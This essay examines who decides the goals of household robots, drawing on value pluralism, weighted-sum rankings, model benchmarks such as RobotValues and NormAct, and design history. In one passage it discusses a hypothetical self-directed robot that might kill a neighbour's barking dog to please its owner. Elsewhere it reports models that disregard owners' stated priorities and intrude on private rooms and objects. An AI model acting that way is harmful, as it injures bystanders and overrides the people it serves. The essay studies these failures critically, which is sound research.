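# Who should decide what robots in daily life aim for, and how designers can avoid imposing one view of a good life

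## Robots in daily life, their goals, and rival views of a good life

A pervasive robot is a robot that acts in places where people live, work or move about, and so affects people who did not choose it. Examples include vacuum robots, delivery robots on pavements, guide robots in hotel lobbies and the humanoids that several companies now offer for housework. Engineers build these robots to bring about some outcomes and avoid others, and when two of a robot's aims conflict, one has to take priority. Whoever sets that priority has a say in how other people live. Who that should be is partly an engineering question, but it also belongs to an old argument in moral and political philosophy about whether there is one best way to live.

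When an owner tells a home robot to keep the house tidy, the instruction leaves open nearly everything about what to clean and when. A half-built toy railway on the carpet could be a mess, or a game that will continue tomorrow. If someone is asleep on the sofa, vacuuming will wake them, and so will asking whether to vacuum. One member of the household may see a stack of old newspapers as rubbish while another wants them for a scrapbook, and a wrong guess is hard to undo once the rubbish has been collected. People who share a house argue about such things and mostly reach compromises that they never write down.

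*Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* describes how Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, had a robot clear a living room using its control model, Helix 02. The robot wiped a surface, scooped toy blocks from a table into a bin, tossed a pillow back onto the couch, and used the remote control to switch off the television. The difficulties Figure lists are physical: scattered objects, narrow gaps between furniture, and towels that change shape in the hand. But the demonstration reflects a standard of tidiness in which blocks belong in a container and the television should be off.

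That standard also matters when the company measures success. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's later model, Helix 2.5, completed 56% of trials in 30 homes where it had never trained. The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task, so someone first had to decide what a finished living room looks like.

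### Four decisions inside one instruction

Talk of "the robot's values" tends to run together four decisions, which different people make at different times.

The manufacturer usually decides what the robot is for, taking into account what will sell, and in a hospital or care home the managers who buy it narrow the job further. Figure put tidying the living room "near the top of the list" of jobs for a home robot. Tuesday Labs, a New York startup, is taking deposits on Voxel, a two-legged robot with a projected price of $20,000, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news. Voxel is meant to tidy rooms, fetch things, water plants and tell owners where it last saw their keys. To help find keys, a robot must keep some record of what it has seen around the house, so the choice of purpose also affects privacy.

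Engineers and the people who assemble training data mostly determine how the robot's goals are ranked, including whether quiet or order gives way when the two conflict. Engineers can write some priorities in by hand, such as stopping when a child runs across the robot's path, while the robot learns others from examples. Figure describes Helix as learning its strategies directly from data, without a specially engineered controller for each behaviour. In a system like that, the people who choose the examples may rank goals without writing the ranking down.

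A robot's default is what it does when nobody has told it otherwise. A product team normally sets the default, and the owner can change it if there is a setting and the owner finds it. Robots that rank goals the same way can still have different defaults. Two robots might both put people's belongings ahead of a clear floor, but one might ask about every scrap of paper while the other sweeps all doubtful items into a box for later.

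Industrial designers, writers and, in Voxel's case, a film animator decide how the robot looks and speaks. The animator, Alonso Martinez, formerly of Pixar, advises Tuesday Labs on the robot's personality. These choices matter because a friendly offer to clear the table is probably harder to refuse than a beep.

Distinguishing these decisions helps avoid confusion, because a company can let its customers make one and keep the rest, so "the user decides" and "the company decides" can both be true of the same robot. Choosing a robot's name and voice, for example, does not change how it ranks its goals. Even an owner who can rank quiet above tidiness still has a robot whose makers decided that it should watch for keys.

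### Goals, values and norms

Here, a goal is a state of affairs that a robot acts to bring about, such as blocks in the bin or a clear hallway. A value is what makes a goal worth pursuing, such as safety, order, privacy or company. One goal may serve several values, as a clear hallway is both neater and safer. The same value may also call for different goals in different homes. To protect privacy, a robot might keep a bedroom door closed in one flat and stay out of the only shared room in another.

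Researchers disagree about what a value is. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed 43 papers on robots in healthcare, education and private homes, and considered several definitions. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as deeply held beliefs, tied to emotion, that move people towards desirable ends and hold across many situations. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that calling something good means claiming it has other properties that give people reasons to behave in certain ways towards it. Abbo and colleagues adopt Scanlon's account because it imposes fewer constraints. If values are beliefs, a designer can learn a household's values with a good questionnaire, but if they are a matter of reasons, the household might be mistaken about some of them and the designer would also have to listen to arguments.

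A social norm is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because others in their group expect it, such as taking off shoes at the door. Norms apply to particular actions, whereas a value like cleanliness or respect applies to many situations. People may keep following a norm long after they have forgotten its purpose. For example, a family may still reserve its front room for guests though no one remembers why, and a robot that learned by watching them would pick up the habit without learning the reason for it.

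### Where the robots are, and whom they affect

Most robots in daily life are simple machines. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a press release from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports that sales of consumer robots rose 37% to almost 34.2 million in 2025. Suppliers also sold almost 250,000 professional service robots, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. The next largest group was hospitality robots, used mostly for guiding visitors, giving information in public places and telepresence, followed by professional cleaning robots. About 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold. The federation bases these figures on a sample of 238 suppliers and does not scale them up to the whole industry, so the true totals are presumably higher.

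Robots for care at home are rare compared with robots for chores. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025), robots for domestic chores made up 97% of the 20.1 million consumer robots sold in 2024, while the federation registered only 536 sales of robots for home care. Research on robots' values focuses more on care. Of the 43 papers that Abbo and colleagues reviewed, 24 dealt with healthcare and one with the home, partly because the review excluded service robots, which make up most of what people buy. The papers' authors all worked in North America or Western Europe. Much of what scholars have written about robots' values therefore concerns patients and older people in a few rich countries.

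The evidence on humanoid robots in the home still comes mainly from trials and orders. Tuesday Labs is aiming for American deliveries in 2028 or later. Its rival 1X is taking orders for its NEO robot at $20,000, or $499 a month, and Salvador notes that the company advertises first American deliveries in 2026. NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners will be able to book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores.

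That booking shows why bystanders make the question harder for a robot than for a private gadget. Someone who buys a poor electric toothbrush bears the consequences and can stop using it. Someone who books a remote supervisor for the laundry may also expose a babysitter or a visiting friend to a stranger's view without their agreement. Abbo and colleagues list this kind of intrusion on bystanders as a problem of consent. Robots affect bystanders in other ways too. A robot that clears the table moves everyone's things, one on a hospital ward passes patients who had no part in buying it, and one on a pavement passes people who do not know its settings. The owner's agreement does not cover these other stakeholders, a term for anyone a robot affects, whether or not that person uses it.

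Owning a robot also does not fully settle how it may treat its owner. Suppose an elderly woman keeps a worn rug from her first home in her hallway. If the makers program the robot to roll up the rug overnight so that she will not trip, they are treating her paternalistically, because they interfere with her choice without her consent and for her own good. If the robot rolls it up because her grandson keeps tripping on it, the interference protects somebody else and needs a different justification.

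### One best life, or several

Deciding what to do about the rug means weighing safety against attachment to the past, and how much each should count depends on a view of the good life, or how it is worthwhile to live. In *The 'Good Life' in Intercultural Information Ethics*, Pak-Hang Wong takes the central question to be "How should I live?" and contrasts it with questions about what is right or just. A person can fail to do the best thing without wronging anyone. Wong argues that norms minimal enough for every cultural tradition to accept can rule out some conduct but cannot recommend one permitted way of living over another. For example, a ban on robots that injure people or secretly film guests does not settle whether a home should be spotless or full of half-finished projects.

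Wong does not think the boundary is sharp, though. Even the American philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice relies on a list of "primary goods", which people need whatever their plans in life, and drawing up such a list takes some idea of what a good life requires.

Designers may be unable to work out a single best life and build robots to support it, because genuine values can conflict. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin makes the best-known case for such conflict in his 1958 essay *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Berlin argues that nothing guarantees in advance that some arrangement of life will satisfy all genuine values. In experience, he says, people face choices between "ends equally ultimate, and claims equally absolute", some of which can succeed only at the expense of others. Justice can conflict with generosity, and loyalty to friends with loyalty to the public. The view that there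 are several basic values, which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one, is called value pluralism. Berlin concludes that people prize the freedom to choose because their ends conflict, and that this freedom would lose its central importance in a world without such conflict.

Many pluralists add that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale orders them by importance. For example, the life of a nun and the life of a mother each contain goods that the other shuts out, and no purely rational measure shows which is preferable. If the two lives were equal in value, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly warmer convent, should decide the choice, but for most women it would not. Likewise, making the rug slightly less slippery does not settle whether the old woman should keep it. If a robot ranks its goals by a single score, someone must still decide how to weigh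 falls against memories.

Monism is the opposing view that all values come down to one. The political theorist Alan Brown defended it against Berlin, arguing that people value freedom, equality and other things for what they contribute to the human good, and can compare them by that contribution. If he is right, the question about the rug has a correct answer, however hard it is to find. Berlin's appeal to experience does not refute this, because a monist also expects values to clash, but as means to a single end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that Berlin's statement of pluralism contains many ambiguities. A monist can still object to designers who impose their own view, on the grounds that a team in California has little idea what a rug adds to a particular woman's life, but this objection weakens as the robot learns more about her. Berlin thought it dangerous to believe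 in a final harmony of values, because any loss of freedom could then seem justified if it brought the harmony closer.

Berlin rejected the common view that pluralism is a form of relativism, which holds that value judgements are true only relative to a culture or a person. In remarks reproduced in the blog post *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007), he denies that preferring kindness to concentration camps is like preferring coffee with milk. He holds that human values are many but finite in number, "let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26". A pluralist can therefore say that a household is wrong to humiliate its cleaner, while a relativist can say only that this is wrong by some standard.

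Relativists and pluralists also object to imposition on different grounds. The relativist argues that designers have no standpoint outside their own culture from which to call their kind of tidiness better. This defence is weaker than it looks, because it leaves the relativist no grounds to object to designers whose culture approves of imposing its ways on others. The pluralist objects that building a single ranking into every home deprives people of real goods and of a choice that was theirs to make. But Berlin counted liberty as one value among several, so pluralism does not guarantee that the woman's freedom to keep her rug outweighs her safety.

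Rawls's "reasonable pluralism" is a claim about people's outlooks, while Berlin's similar-sounding view is about how many true values there are. As Wong quotes him, Rawls holds that modern societies contain many "incompatible yet reasonable comprehensive doctrines", meaning religious, philosophical and moral outlooks that include ideals of character, friendship and family life. Even a devout believer in one supreme good can accept that reasonable neighbours disagree. Rawls proposes setting these doctrines aside in political argument and looking for an overlapping consensus, terms that people can endorse from within their different outlooks. On this view, designers should not impose their view of the good life even if it is right, because they would be using power over people who reasonably reject it.

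However, Rawls was writing about political institutions, and a company that sells robots differs from a state because dissatisfied buyers can return what they bought. The comparison is closer for a flatmate who did not want the robot, or for a patient who cannot leave the ward it patrols.

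## How a robot ranks its goals, and what current models prefer

A hospital robot might put its delivery round ahead of a patient's afternoon sleep without any one person having decided that it should. Engineers write some priorities by hand, but a robot can also pick up priorities from people's feedback or from the general-purpose AI model that plans its actions, and some researchers are designing robots that set their own goals. A single product may combine all of these. The source of a ranking affects who could have made it differently and how easily anyone can find and change it.

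### Where a ranking comes from

Rules that engineers write are the easiest to inspect. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) call hardwired aims, such as keeping the battery charged, "needs". Designers can also give a rule absolute priority, and some companies write "constitutions" of rules for their robots.

In *What if*, the roboticists Rolf and Crook doubt that such rules can guide a robot through unfamiliar situations. Designers would have to foresee every circumstance, which they cannot do for a robot that moves among people. Simple rules also give little help when every available action does some harm, and adding more rules makes contradictions harder to avoid. Rolf and Crook add that built-in ethics may reflect the designers' preferences more than those of the people who live with the robot.

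Engineers can train a robot on people's feedback instead of writing out the ranking of its goals. In one common method, people look at two possible behaviours and pick the better one, and engineers adjust the robot's scoring until it predicts these choices. Baldassarre and colleagues call an aim that a robot learns from its user a "mission". Their example is sorting fruit into separate containers, which could mean bananas in a basket in one kitchen and pears on a plate in another. The robot may misunderstand what the user wants, which they consider one of the main unsolved problems. They also note that a robot needs some hardwired criterion before it can learn a mission. Someone has to build it to seek out certain people and treat their reactions as guidance, and that person decides whether a visitor's disapproval counts as much as the owner's.

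Many newer robots get part of their ranking of goals from a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text and, in a robot, chooses the next action. Developers train these models on large collections of pictures and writing, mostly for purposes unrelated to housework. The trained model will still tend to put mopping the floor ahead of comforting a person, or the reverse, even if nobody on the robot's team chose that order or knows about it. The team can find out the order only by testing the model.

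### Goals that a robot sets for itself

Rolf and Crook consider a robot that has run out of instructions. They ask how its ethics could work if someone built it to invent its own goals, but they do not argue that anyone should.

In their proposal, the robot has a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from any state of the world. Part of the reward concerns the robot itself, such as staying in working order. The rest is social and includes obedience, empathy with the owner's likes and dislikes, and acceptance by the people around it. The robot adjusts these social parts as it sees how people react. Because the function also covers states the robot has never experienced, the robot can look for one with a high predicted value and adopt it as a goal. If it has seen that cake pleases its owner, it may predict that the owner would be happy and grateful to have one, and start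 baking. The robot evaluates instructions the same way, with obedience as one value among several, so it could in principle fetch cash from a bank but refuse to steal it.

Much of the robot's ethical behaviour depends on expected social acceptance, which lets it adapt to the unwritten expectations of the people it lives with. Its designers may not share those expectations or even know about them. But a robot that extrapolates has to guess, and Rolf and Crook give examples of bad guesses. The cake might contain something that a visitor is allergic to, or the robot might cook beef burgers for a hungry guest who turns out to be vegetarian. A robot that notices how much its owner dislikes the neighbours' barking dog might injure or kill the dog to keep it quiet.

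Better predictions would prevent the mistake with the burgers, but they might not save the dog. A robot that has learned almost entirely from its owner may predict the owner's relief quite accurately but the neighbours' feelings poorly. A robot can also gain acceptance by behaving badly. Rolf and Crook cite Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. They conclude that a robot that learns its ethics socially may fail in the ways that people do.

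*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ValuePlanner, a simulated household agent that generates its own goals in a related way. A language model proposes goals that should increase the agent's total value, and a second language model acts as a critic and looks for better ones. A conventional planning program then works out the steps to reach each goal, or shows that none exist. The agent is more like a resident than a servant, with simulated hunger and tiredness, and its character depends on how much weight it gives to each value. From the same starting point, it chose leisure under "Hedonist" weights and cleaning under "Steward" weights.

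The researchers also had to choose which values the agent could have. They started with the ten in Schwartz's theory and dropped power, tradition and universalism because they saw no place for them in the daily life of a single agent at home. They merged care for others with rule-following, since nobody else lives in the simulated house. These simplifications are sensible for a simulation with one resident, but they would matter a great deal in a real home. An agent with no value for tradition can't directly account for what a worn rug means to a woman who brought it from her first home, whatever weights its owner picks.

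### Adding the values up

ValuePlanner's total is a weighted sum, which is about the simplest way to turn several values into one ranking:

score(action) = sum, over all values, of (weight of the value × how well the action serves it)

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a scene that shows how this works. A robot is clearing a storage area to make room for new shelves, moving boxes and other items into bins for donation or disposal. It comes in with an empty bin and finds a woman absorbed in the mementos in an open box. Suppose the robot can either keep clearing or wait, and only order and respect for the mementos are at stake. The scores and weights below are invented for illustration.

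| Action | Order | Respect for mementos | Total if order weighs 0.6 and respect 0.4 | Total if order weighs 0.4 and respect 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the boxes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

With the first set of weights, clearing scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 and waiting scores 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the robot clears. Swapping the weights makes it wait. The robot's choice switches when order has a weight of about 0.54, so a small change near that point can change whether it leaves the woman in peace.

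The ranking also depends on the scores, which estimate how well each action serves each value. If someone decides that clearing shows the mementos no respect, and scores it 0 instead of 0.2, clearing drops to 0.54 and ties with waiting, even though order still has the larger weight. An owner who can adjust the weights therefore shares control with whoever or whatever sets the scores. In ValuePlanner, language models set them.

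A weighted sum assumes that order and respect can be measured on one scale and exchanged at a fixed rate. With the first set of weights, a gain of 0.2 in order always makes up for a loss of 0.3 in respect, however little respect is left. Perfect order would outweigh complete disregard for the mementos. The slightest improvement also breaks a tie, so in the tied case above, stacking the boxes a little more neatly would be reason enough to go ahead.

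Pluralists who think some values are incommensurable deny that a robot's goals can all be ranked on one numerical scale. They argue that small improvements often don't settle a choice between very different goods, just as making a convent slightly warmer doesn't settle whether someone should become a nun. Monists accept such a ranking in principle and question only whether the numbers are right.

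An engineer might reply that the robot has to do something, since waiting is also a choice, and that the sum is just a way of deciding, not a measure of what mementos are worth. That is a fair defence of using numbers, but if the weights do not measure anything, whoever sets them needs some other reason for choosing 0.6 over 0.4. Engineers could also forbid the robot to throw away personal belongings without permission, however untidy the room, or have it ask whenever two totals are close. Asking interrupts the woman too, though probably less than emptying the box would.

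### What ten models choose by default

Vision-language models don't have hand-set weights like these, so Han and colleagues inferred the models' rankings from their choices. They built RobotValues, which has 8,707 household scenes and 59,612 candidate actions, about seven per scene. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot can clean up the water before someone slips, or it can try to comfort her.

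Photographing thousands of such moments in real homes would raise privacy problems, so AI models produced nearly all of the material. Language models used short profiles of real World Values Survey respondents from 64 countries to write situations in which reasonable people could disagree about what the robot should do. They then proposed 17 actions for each situation, each meant to favour a different value. The values came from the review by Abbo and colleagues and from a list of ten norms for household robots in Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*. The language models also wrote a first-person reaction to each action for everyone affected, and used these reactions to label the action with the value it put first. An image generator drew the scene from the robot's position. Automatic checks, followed by one researcher's review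 of every remaining image, cut the 16,000 planned scenes to 8,707.

Han and colleagues gave ten models the picture, a short description and the list of actions, and told them to choose the most appropriate action. They ran each scene five times with the actions in a different order each time, since models can favour an option because of its place in the list.

To turn the choices into a ranking of values, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that ranks competitors by the results of contests between pairs. It gives each value a positive number, its worth *w*, so that

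P(value *i* beats value *j*) = *w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ)

If safety had a worth of 3 and privacy a worth of 1, a safety action would beat a privacy action in three contests out of four. Each choice counts as several contests. When a model chooses to mop the hallway, safety beats the value behind every action the model passed over, excluding other safety actions. An algorithm finds the worths that best fit all the wins and losses. Han and colleagues report the logarithm of each worth minus the average logarithm, so zero marks the average, and a gap of 0.7 between two values means odds of about two to one that the higher one wins.

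In RobotValues, 27% of the actions are labeled with safety and 8% with privacy. This difference does not by itself raise safety's rank, because appearing in more actions gives a value more chances to lose as well as to win. A model that chose at random would give every value roughly the same score.

The ten models' choices followed a pattern. Safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are already doing) scored consistently high, while privacy and security (here, safeguarding sensitive information) scored low across several models. Many households might be happy with a careful, obliging robot that is not especially discreet. But a resident whose main worry is being watched would get a robot that ranks privacy near the bottom, and would find no warning of this on the box.

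It is harder to tell whether the models undervalue privacy. Han and colleagues call the low scores concerning because earlier studies found that privacy affects people's willingness to use household robots, but Han and colleagues did not ask people to choose among the same actions. The Bradley-Terry method also gives each value a single score across all scenes, much as a weighted sum uses one set of weights. A model could choose actions that protect privacy in bathrooms but not in kitchens, and its score would show only the average.

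### Asking for a different priority

An owner who dislikes a robot's default priorities might tell it to put a different value first, and a manufacturer could offer this as a personal setting. Han and colleagues tested the idea by naming a value in the prompt and checking whether the model chose an action that served it. The models did so 65% to 80% of the time when the named value matched the one behind their default choice, but only 13% to 25% of the time when the two conflicted. Random choice would have scored about 20%.

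A model that ignored the request and stuck to its default would be wrong in almost every case where the two conflict. The request must therefore have changed some choices. But the new action often served neither the default value nor the requested one, so for an owner the result is much the same as having no setting.

In conflicting cases, the models usually failed even when they could tell which action served the requested value. Han and colleagues asked them separately which value each action put first. Where a model answered correctly, it still followed the request only 16% to 29% of the time. More specific requests helped slightly. When the prompt named a particular concern from the scene, such as protecting an item labelled for an allergy, accuracy in conflicting cases ranged from 16% to 31%.

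Further training made a far bigger difference. The researchers trained one of the smallest models, Qwen3-VL-2B, on 70% of the scenes, each time giving it a requested value and the matching action. On scenes they had held back, its accuracy in conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%. This suggests that a manufacturer could make good progress in training its robots to follow such requests.

The improvement was much smaller on a different kind of test, in which the model had to choose written responses that reflected one of Schwartz's values: accuracy rose from 48% to 53.5%. Part of what the model learned may have been RobotValues' own way of labelling actions. Those labels depend on how language models imagined residents would react, and a real household could disagree. A woman sorting through her mementos might see a waiting robot as respectful, or she might feel that it was staring at her.

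RobotValues tests only the choices models make, and no robot carried them out. AI models also wrote both the scenes and the residents' reactions. The automatic filter for the scenes was imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100, and the filter's decisions to keep or reject a scene had an F1 score of 0.68 against theirs, where 1 would mean full agreement on which scenes to keep. Most of the ten models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and robotics researchers can run all ten themselves. Han and colleagues left out general-purpose commercial systems such as ChatGPT. They considered Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model made for robots, but its cost and usage limits made a full test impractical.

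### Tests on more capable models

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading commercial models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 550 simulated scenes. The models had to plan a series of actions towards an ordinary goal rather than choose from a list. They could reach the goal with or without breaking a social norm that the instructions did not mention. In one task, the model is visiting a friend who wants help finding a ball. The ball is in someone else's bedroom, and the door is open.

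The models reached their goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the unstated norm in only 24.7%. A broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. The change was especially large for private rooms, where stating the rule increased the share of trials in which the models stayed out from 0.7% to 71.3%.

More capable models may therefore be easier to redirect than the small ones in RobotValues, but the two tests are not directly comparable. A rule against entering bedrooms without permission specifies the behavior, whereas a model asked to put privacy first must work out which action does that. Even with the exact rule, the models both followed the norm and reached the goal in only about half of the trials. As the prompts became more explicit, a growing share of trials failed because the model achieved one at the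 expense of the other.

Zhao and colleagues also looked into why models break norms that they can follow when told. When they gave Gemini 3 Pro a written description of the relevant facts in each scene, without stating the norm, its compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1%. Giving it five general norms retrieved from a large database raised compliance only to 24.5%. They conclude that the model has more trouble noticing what matters in a scene than knowing the norms. But some of the descriptions came close to stating the norm. The one for private rooms, for example, told the model to consider whether it should go in. The simulated scenes were also simple, and Zhao and colleagues warn that their norms are not universal across cultures.

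If they are right, changing a robot's weights will not always change its behaviour. In a weighted sum, even a heavily weighted value adds nothing to the total if the robot does not detect that an action affects it.

Shen, Li and Li (2025), in *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between judging an action and planning one. In one test, they gave 16 models signs that one of the objects on a surface was private, such as a surprise present that someone had just hidden, and then told them to move everything off the surface. The models' plans disturbed the private object in 71% to 98% of cases. But when given three possible actions, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose an acceptable one 98% to 100% of the time, depending on how much reasoning it did first. RobotValues also relies on choices from a list, so it may overstate how well a model would behave when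 it has to plan for itself.

Shen and colleagues also noticed that when human raters disagreed about an action, the models' ratings were much closer together than the humans' were. Only five people rated the actions, all with PhD-level education and familiar with American norms, so the public's views probably vary more than theirs did. If models are this uniform more generally, households with quite different ideas about what counts as intrusive could end up with robots that all apply the same standard.

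### How people rank the same norms

People's own rankings depend on where they live and on the details of the situation. Li and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States and 435 in China to imagine a robot at home in 15 scenarios, most of which set two or three norms against each other. Respondents rated each possible action from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for four of the scenarios:

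| What the robot might do | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| In an emergency, enter the bathroom at once | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| In an emergency, knock on the bathroom door first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Interrupt dinner to warn everyone of a guest's allergy | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| Take no action about the allergy | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| Judge an outfit honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| Judge an outfit tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 |
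| Ask the owner for missing payment details | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| Look up the payment details in past purchases | 3.72 | 4.47 |

In the bathroom and outfit scenarios, people in the two countries ranked the actions in opposite orders. A robot with one fixed default for bathroom emergencies would therefore go against the average preference in one of the countries. In the other two scenarios, both groups had the same top choice. They preferred the robot to ask for payment details in one, and to tell only the host about the allergy in the other.

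In the payment scenario, people in both countries wanted the robot to protect sensitive information even though this slowed it down, which makes the models' low scores for security look more worrying. The models' defaults fit better with the hallway scenario, where both groups wanted the robot to accommodate someone walking towards it on the wrong side by making way. These comparisons are loose, because Li and colleagues analysed only six scenarios in detail and the models chose in thousands of different ones.

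Details within a scenario also changed the ratings. People were more willing for the robot to barge into the bathroom for a fire than for a burst pipe. Chinese respondents wanted more honesty about a stranger's outfit (5.61) than about their own (4.16), while whose outfit it was made no significant difference to Americans. American respondents were more willing for the robot to tell an investigator the truth about an accident when its owner was not to blame.

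Some of the differences between the two groups may not be cultural. Li and colleagues recruited both groups online, and the Chinese respondents were about ten years younger on average and more often women. Respondents were also judging imaginary robots, in 2019 or earlier, and opinions may change once people have had a real one intrude on their privacy.

Even a real difference between the countries may not be a difference in values. Two groups can disagree because they give safety different weights in the sum or because they differ over how much danger there is. Li and colleagues suggest that different views of the danger may explain the ratings in the allergy scenario, since food allergies are less common in Asian countries and people there take them less seriously. A designer who took the ratings as proof that Chinese households care less about safety might give it a lower weight in every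 situation, and the robot would then take fewer precautions against fires and falls as well.

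## How designers' tastes and ways of living become norms

A company that makes a robot for homes in general has to imagine who will live with it. Suppose the designers mostly rent modern flats with bare floors, and picture customers who do the same. Customers with bare floors get a clean home without effort, but the robot catches on rug fringes, and an elderly woman with a worn rug in her hallway has to free it every evening. After a month she rolls up the rug. Some of her neighbours do the same, shops begin to advertise "robot-ready" rugs, and few customers report trouble with fringes in the company's next survey. The designers conclude that they built the robot for a normal home, which is now true because people have changed their homes to suit the robot.

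In this invented story, the designers pictured a typical user and built the robot for that person, without anyone deciding that rugs were bad. The robot worked best for people who lived like the imagined user, and others changed their habits to get the same benefit. Eventually, the designers' picture seemed like a plain fact about how people live. Researchers have good evidence that designers picture users and build for them, but much less evidence that whole populations then come to accept that picture.

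### Scripts

The sociologist Madeleine Akrich argues in *The De-Scription of Technical Objects*, a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), that designers build their guesses about users into objects. They guess at users' tastes, skills, motives and even political prejudices, then design the object to work if the guesses are right. Akrich calls the result a "script" because, like a film script, it lays down a setting, the characters and what they are supposed to do. Her examples include tools as simple as an Angolan hoe with two handles, for women who carry children on their backs, and a labourer's stake that takes two people to drive in. But users may refuse the role they are given or invent a different one.

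Akrich's study of a solar lighting kit shows how a script can shut people out even when nobody intends it to. A French government agency hoped to promote new sources of energy, find a market for French solar cells and bring light to poorer countries. The kit had a panel, a battery and a fluorescent lamp. Its wires came in fixed lengths with non-standard plugs, so people could not easily adapt it to rooms of different sizes. Markets outside the capital stocked neither the right tubes nor the watertight batteries. The contractor who installed the kits forbade users to call a local electrician and offered to visit twice a year instead. The designers had also left out a separate switch because people might use it to tamper with the circuit.

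These decisions seemed reasonable to the designers. Longer wires would have reduced the kit's performance, and ordinary plugs would have let people interfere with the kit and perhaps damage it. But the designers' clients were the agency donating the kits and the governments accepting them, so the designers prioritized a kit that always worked over one that its users could repair.

Before leaving Paris for Africa, Akrich had not thought the plugs or the batteries important. She noticed them only when she could compare the real users with the imagined user. A robotics company that tests its products in its own laboratory or in its employees' homes is in much the same position as Akrich was before her trip.

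### Taste as a programme for living

Unlike the designers of the lighting kit, some of Europe's most admired designers meant to tell people how to live. For more than a century, they treated the look of a chair or a house as part of a plan for a better society.

The Arts and Crafts movement began in Britain in the middle of the nineteenth century. The critic John Ruskin and the designer William Morris disliked the shoddy goods that factories produced and the dangerous conditions in which people made them. They favoured handmade things in a rural style. For Morris, a socialist, better design was part of a political programme, and in his novel *News from Nowhere* (1890) he imagined a country where nobody has to work against their will. His hand-printed fabrics therefore reflected his views about work as well as his taste in furnishings. The German design theorist Gert Selle called the movement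 a utopia of restoration because it aimed to bring back a natural way of life that industry had spoiled.

The modernists of the 1920s and 1930s, including those associated with New Objectivity, had social aims too but welcomed factory production. They wanted goods to be mass-produced cheaply, and designed houses as plain blocks and chairs out of bent metal tube. Many of them were radical socialists, and some went to work in the Soviet Union. The architect Le Corbusier thought that well-planned buildings could calm social unrest, and told his readers the choice was "architecture or revolution". Unlike Morris, who had hoped to recover an older way of life, these designers expected rational surroundings to produce a new kind of society.

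*Gute Form*, or "good form", was the later modernism of the 1960s and 1970s, and the Ulm School of Design in Germany largely decided what counted as good. The style's best-known products are the plain shavers and other appliances that designers such as Dieter Rams made for Braun. The Ulm designers no longer assumed that everyone's needs were obvious and the same, and they researched what users needed. But they still thought an honest object should show its function and have no decoration. Whether or not its engineers know of the Ulm School, a home robot that treats a surface as finished when it is bare probably owes something to this taste.

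Postmodern designers rebelled against modernism from about 1980. They brought back ornament, borrowed from historical styles and made furniture that was often meant to amuse or provoke, such as Ettore Sottsass's Carlton bookcase. The design historian J. W. Drukker thinks this was when designers gave up on improving society. The architecture writers José Gámez and Susan Rogers think instead that diversity became the new social ideal, and that designers should support many ways of living rather than try to perfect one.

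A robot with a personal setting for everything would come close to that ideal, but it too is designed for a typical user, an individual with preferences to express. In a household where the grandmother decides how the kitchen runs and nobody minds, a robot that asks each family member what they would like has already changed how the household makes decisions.

This history is better evidence of what designers intended than of how their objects affected people. Until the period of Gute Form, most of the work was too expensive for the people it was supposed to help. Similar designs also served opposed political causes. Le Corbusier was inspired by the Soviet Union, but he later worked for the Vichy government in France and accepted an invitation from Mussolini to lecture. Nobody can infer a way of life from a tubular chair or a robot's casing without knowing who has to live with it and under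 what conditions.

### The family that robots would serve

During Shinzō Abe's first term as prime minister, in 2006 and 2007, the Japanese government launched Innovation 25, a plan to bring robots into everyday life across Japan by 2025. The plan included an illustrated account of a typical household, the fictional Inobe family, whose name is short for *inobēshon*, or innovation. A married couple live with their children and the grandparents. Their robots, including a humanoid housekeeper, relieve the wife of housework, childcare and elder care, and she works from home.

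The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson (2018), in *Looking Ahead by Going Back*, argues that "renovation" would be a more accurate name for the plan, because the new technology is meant for a traditional household headed by a man. Young Japanese had been turning away from marriage, and many women did not want to give up careers and independence to look after children and parents-in-law. According to Robertson, the planners assumed that women with robot maids and nannies would be more willing to marry, live with their elders and have more than 1.3 children on average.

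Some women might welcome that arrangement, but a robot that takes over the wife's chores doesn't address why they were hers. The plan could also have shown a woman living alone, or a husband who did half the housework, and a roboticist working from those drawings would have tried to build different machines.

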